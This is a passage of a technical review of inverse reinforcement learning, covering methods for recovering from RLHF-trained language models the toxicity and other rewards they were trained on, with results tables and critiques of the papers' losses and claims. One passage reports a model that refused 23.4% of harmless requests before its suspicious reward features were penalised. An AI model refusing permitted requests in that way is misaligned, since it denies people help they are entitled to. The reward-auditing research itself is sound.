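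MandRIL reduces the total number of demonstrations needed only if there are many new tasks or the training demonstrations have already been recorded. A laboratory that had to collect five demonstrations for each of 1,004 training tasks, and then saved 15 on each new task, would need about 335 new tasks to save as many as it had collected. Liu and Zhang add that methods of this kind usually also need access to all the training environments. BASIS replaces work by demonstrators with work by designers and computation. This is worthwhile if a simulator already exists and rewards for simple tasks are easy to write, but not if the aim of using IRL was to avoid writing rewards.

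None of these experiments compares human-taught features, known rewards and meta-learning, and none includes FIRL or Efficient Lifelong IRL as a baseline. They show that extra information can help, but not which sources help more. The 2025 comparison in *Masked IRL* is the most direct recent evidence, but it is between different ways of using language.

Some newer methods try to reduce these drawbacks. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as program code from demonstrations, and improves the code through evolutionary search. The method builds a library of reward functions when it is applied to several tasks at once. A designer can read and correct the code, as with FIRL's conjunctions.

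Behaviour foundation models build on successor features but, unlike BASIS, don't need known rewards. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) describes a version that pre-trains on a fixed exploratory dataset without task rewards, then uses an expert's demonstrations to find a short vector that describes the task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also keeps the learned features and policies fixed and adjusts only that vector. The approach still depends on what the features can express. According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), the linear link between rewards and task vectors blurs rewards that depend on precise locations. A robot might then learn to avoid the general area around the laptop, including the space where the person is sitting.

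## What has inverse reinforcement learning recovered from language models?

Language models have already learned features. To predict the next word, a model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and a weighted sum of those numbers can serve as a reward. Since 2024, researchers have applied IRL to language models mainly to infer which reward the developers trained them on.

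In the usual translation, a prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action, after which the episode ends. There are no transitions to estimate and no planning to do. The expert is a model that has gone through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it. The same language model before RLHF supplies the alternatives. Both answer the same prompts, and IRL looks for a reward that ranks the expert's reply o⁺ above the earlier model's reply o⁻:

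w·φ(o⁺) > w·φ(o⁻).

The toxicity experiments below replace the human judgements with an existing classifier that scores how abusive a text is, so the researchers know which reward IRL should find.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates reward inference with a model that completes sentences with an adjective. The model received a reward of about 0.5 for a polite adjective and a penalty of about 0.5 for a toxic one. RLHF reduced the number of toxic completions from 151 of 500 to none, and 499 completions then used an adjective from the polite list. To infer the reward, the researchers compared polite outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the earlier one. Selecting the toxic outputs requires already knowing what the reward is about, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model might not know.

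### Extracting a penalty for toxic text

The main experiments used the 70-million and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small research models. The texts were 2,000 online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, half of them toxic. The extracted reward was a copy of the language model's network with a final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusted the whole network, so the features changed along with the weights.

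Joselowitz and colleagues present Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but running it would require generating new text for every candidate reward. They instead used a fixed set of pairs, each with a non-toxic text and a toxic one. If x is the reward of the non-toxic text minus the reward of the toxic text, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative.

This is maximum-margin IRL only in a loose sense, because the loss doesn't require a margin. The loss keeps falling as x grows, so a very large difference in one pair can offset a mistake in another. The table compares it with a hinge loss. Like MMP's slack, the hinge loss penalizes only differences that fall short of a margin, which is 1 here.

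| | Differences x in two pairs | Loss used in the experiments | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 10 and −2 | −6 | 3 |
| Reward 2 | 2 and 2 | −4 | 0 |

Reward 1 does better on the experimental loss, where lower is better, even though it ranks the second pair in the wrong order. Doubling every reward lowers this loss further, so the size of the rewards depends partly on how long training runs.

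An earlier version of the paper reports that the best extracted rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 80.4% accuracy for the 70M model and 78.2% for the 410M model. A later version breaks down the errors on held-out comments and adds two models whose toxicity RLHF had barely reduced. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half the comments were toxic.

| Reward extracted from | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments passed | Accuracy |
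|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M model | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| 70M model, failed RLHF | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 410M model, failed RLHF | 18.4% | 97.6% | 58.0% |

The failures make sense, because a reward can do little to separate the expert's text from the earlier model's if the two are much alike. The two successful rewards are harder to interpret, because the later version attributes them to "perfect RLHF", which leaves some doubt about whether a trained model or people wrote the example texts. If people wrote them, the first two rows are better evidence about learning from labelled comments than about recovering a reward from a model.

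These accuracies also measure agreement with human labels, while the aim was to recover the original reward. The 410M reward agreed with the original on 72.0% of held-out comments. The useless reward in the third row, which passes every comment, agreed on 64.2%, because the original passes 64.2% of them. A reward that flagged comments at random, at the same rate as the 410M reward, would agree on about 47%, so the method did recover something. But in 14.6% of cases the extracted reward matched the human label and the original did not, and an auditor who wants to know what the model was trained on would count those cases as errors too.

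The rewards also respond differently to small edits to the text. The original reward scored a polite paragraph about deleting a Wikipedia page at 5.21 and a paraphrase of it at 5.28, while the 410M reward scored them at 18.28 and 7.75. Removing the insult from the end of a short complaint raised the original score from 1.28 to 4.13, but raised the 70M score only from 1.37 to 1.39.

For the 70M model, accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% across runs with the same settings and across stages of training. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute this variation to the ambiguity of rewards, though unstable training probably contributed. They found the best rewards only after many attempts, and identifying them requires labels or the original reward.

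For the retraining test, they trained the pre-RLHF model again on the extracted reward. The table, from the earlier version, gives a toxicity ratio on the Jigsaw texts and the probability of a toxic continuation on RealToxicityPrompts, a separate set of sentence openings.

| Training | 70M: Jigsaw | 70M: RealToxicityPrompts | 410M: Jigsaw | 410M: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.056 | 12.4% | 0.068 | 23.7% |
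| Original reward | 0.036 | 4.1% | 0.058 | 23.5% |
| Extracted reward | 0.026 | 3.5% | 0.063 | 24.7% |

The extracted reward clearly worked for the 70M model, reducing toxicity more than the original reward did. That doesn't necessarily mean it was more accurate, because RLHF penalizes moving away from the starting model, and a reward on a larger scale can outweigh that penalty more easily. With the 410M model, the extracted reward helped slightly on Jigsaw and made the other result slightly worse than before RLHF. The original reward had barely changed that result, so there was little behaviour to reproduce.

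### Concentrating on difficult pairs

Several of the same researchers later tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving more weight to the pairs that the current reward handles badly. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two objectives. If Δ is the reward of the expert's reply minus that of the earlier model's, the maximum-margin loss is max(0, 0.8 − Δ), a true hinge loss, and the maximum-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

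| Δ | Maximum-margin loss | Maximum-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| −0.3 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

The algorithm selects *failures* in one of two ways. The first needs no labels and picks pairs whose Δ is negative or small, like the last two rows. Over 100 rounds, the share of pairs it treats as failures falls from 20% to 0. The second uses toxicity labels and picks texts that the current reward puts on the wrong side of 0. In both cases, the algorithm trains a second reward term on only the failures, with a wider margin or a sharper probability model, and adds that term to the ordinary reward.

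Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter constraints shrink the set of acceptable rewards, but for maximum margin this result is weaker than it sounds. If a reward meets a margin of 0.8 on every pair, multiplying it by 1.5 meets a margin of 1.2 on every pair, including the failures. The stricter margin therefore excludes rewards whose scale is too small, but it rules out no ranking of the replies that the looser margin allowed. Any practical benefit must come from how the algorithm trains.

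The researchers trained four small language models with the toxicity classifier as the reward, and collected 20,000 pairs of replies for each. The features came from a separate, frozen sentence encoder followed by a small trainable network. The table shows results for Pythia-410M on test pairs. F1 and AUC measure how well the recovered reward classifies replies (higher is better). STARC measures its distance from the original reward after adjusting for scale and a constant offset (lower is better).

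| Objective | Failures chosen by | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | None (standard IRL) | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin | Labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin | Small differences | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | None (standard IRL) | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy | Labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy | Small differences | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

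The paper's text says the version without labels has the lowest STARC error, but its table shows that version with the highest error under both objectives. Choosing failures by small differences made the learned rewards classify better but match the original reward less closely. Using labels brought them closer to the original, though only slightly for maximum margin.

Failure-aware IRL had the lowest error when pairs contrasting a toxic reply with a non-toxic one were reasonably common. When there were few such pairs, every method did poorly, and failure-aware IRL was sometimes slightly worse than standard IRL.

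In the retraining test with the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model, toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard IRL reward and 4% with the original reward. The paper doesn't say whether the two IRL rewards used maximum margin or maximum entropy, so this result isn't evidence for either method.

### Probabilistic models of the expert

A maximum-margin method returns one reward without showing how many others would fit. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights. An auditor can then distrust the reward on texts where plausible weights give different rewards. The researchers also treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that ambiguity is shrinking. With their logistic model, though, extra pairs narrow the distribution even when they contradict earlier ones, so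 a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward.

Two papers from 2026 use maximum entropy. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume that RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(R), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If training triples the odds of reply A over reply B, A's reward must be higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Ideal RLHF produces exactly this pattern because it penalises moving away from the starting model. As with MaxEnt, behaviour then determines the reward, including its scale, up to a constant for each prompt.

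The method avoids summing over all possible replies by training the reward network to tell one reply by the expert from four by the earlier model. The researchers tested it with five known reward models, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The rank correlation between extracted and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When GPT-4 compared newly trained models with the experts, the new ones won 45.8–49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A standard method that trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward, did slightly better in a direct comparison (49.6% against 48.1%), so extracting a reward isn't necessary for copying behaviour.

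However, a separate reward is easier to inspect. Beigi and colleagues split the reward network's last hidden layer into many features, only a few of which are active for any one reply. The reward is then a weighted sum of learned features, as in much of the work on robots and grids. In a model whose training favoured long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, for habits such as padding and repetition. In another model, which refused too often, they penalised the suspicious features and retrained it. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused about nine in ten harmful requests. The researchers estimated that finding these features takes roughly 100 to 500 known bad replies.

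*rePIRL* (2026) returns to multi-step trajectories, treating each step of a model's reasoning as an action and learning a reward for the steps from expert solutions. It trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's samples to approximate the sum over trajectories that MaxEnt requires. The aim is to train better reasoning models, and there is no known original reward to recover.

### New text, new models and new behaviour

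Most of the agreement scores come from held-out text of the same kind as the training text. Harder tests are less common, and maximum-margin methods have the least evidence.

| What changes | Maximum margin | Maximum entropy or Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Joselowitz and colleagues, for retrained models | Patel and colleagues, for the reward itself |
| The kind of toxic text | Patel and colleagues, objective not stated | Patel and colleagues, objective not stated |
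| The language model trained on the reward | Not reported | Not reported |
| The behaviour, with features learned by IRL kept fixed | Not reported | Not reported |

Patel and colleagues tested transfer to a different dataset by inferring maximum-entropy rewards from Pythia-410M's replies and using them to classify 10,000 comments written by people. The standard reward classified 77.0% correctly, and the failure-aware reward 82.5%. This is good evidence that the rewards work on text from another source, although accuracy was measured against human labels and the behaviour tested was still toxicity.

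They also trained rewards on one kind of toxic text and tested them on others. A reward learned from attacks on people's identity worked well on obscene text, while threats had the least in common with the rest. This may be because insults and obscenities share vocabulary, so a detector for swear words would catch much of both but miss a politely worded threat.

None of these experiments trains one language model on a reward extracted from another. Beigi and colleagues show that their method works with three language models, but they extract a new reward for each. Bou and colleagues apply their method to helpfulness as well as toxicity, with a separate known reward for each. Their features come from a fixed encoder, so IRL only has to learn the weights. The encoder learned those features from ordinary text before any IRL took place, so reusing them resembles feature transfer but does not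 transfer anything learned by IRL.

A researcher could use the five reward models in *IR³* to test directly whether learned features help infer a new reward. The researcher would extract features from a Llama 2 model trained on four of the rewards in turn, keep those features fixed, and infer only new weights for the fifth from a few hundred pairs. They would then compare the result with a reward learned from scratch on the same pairs.
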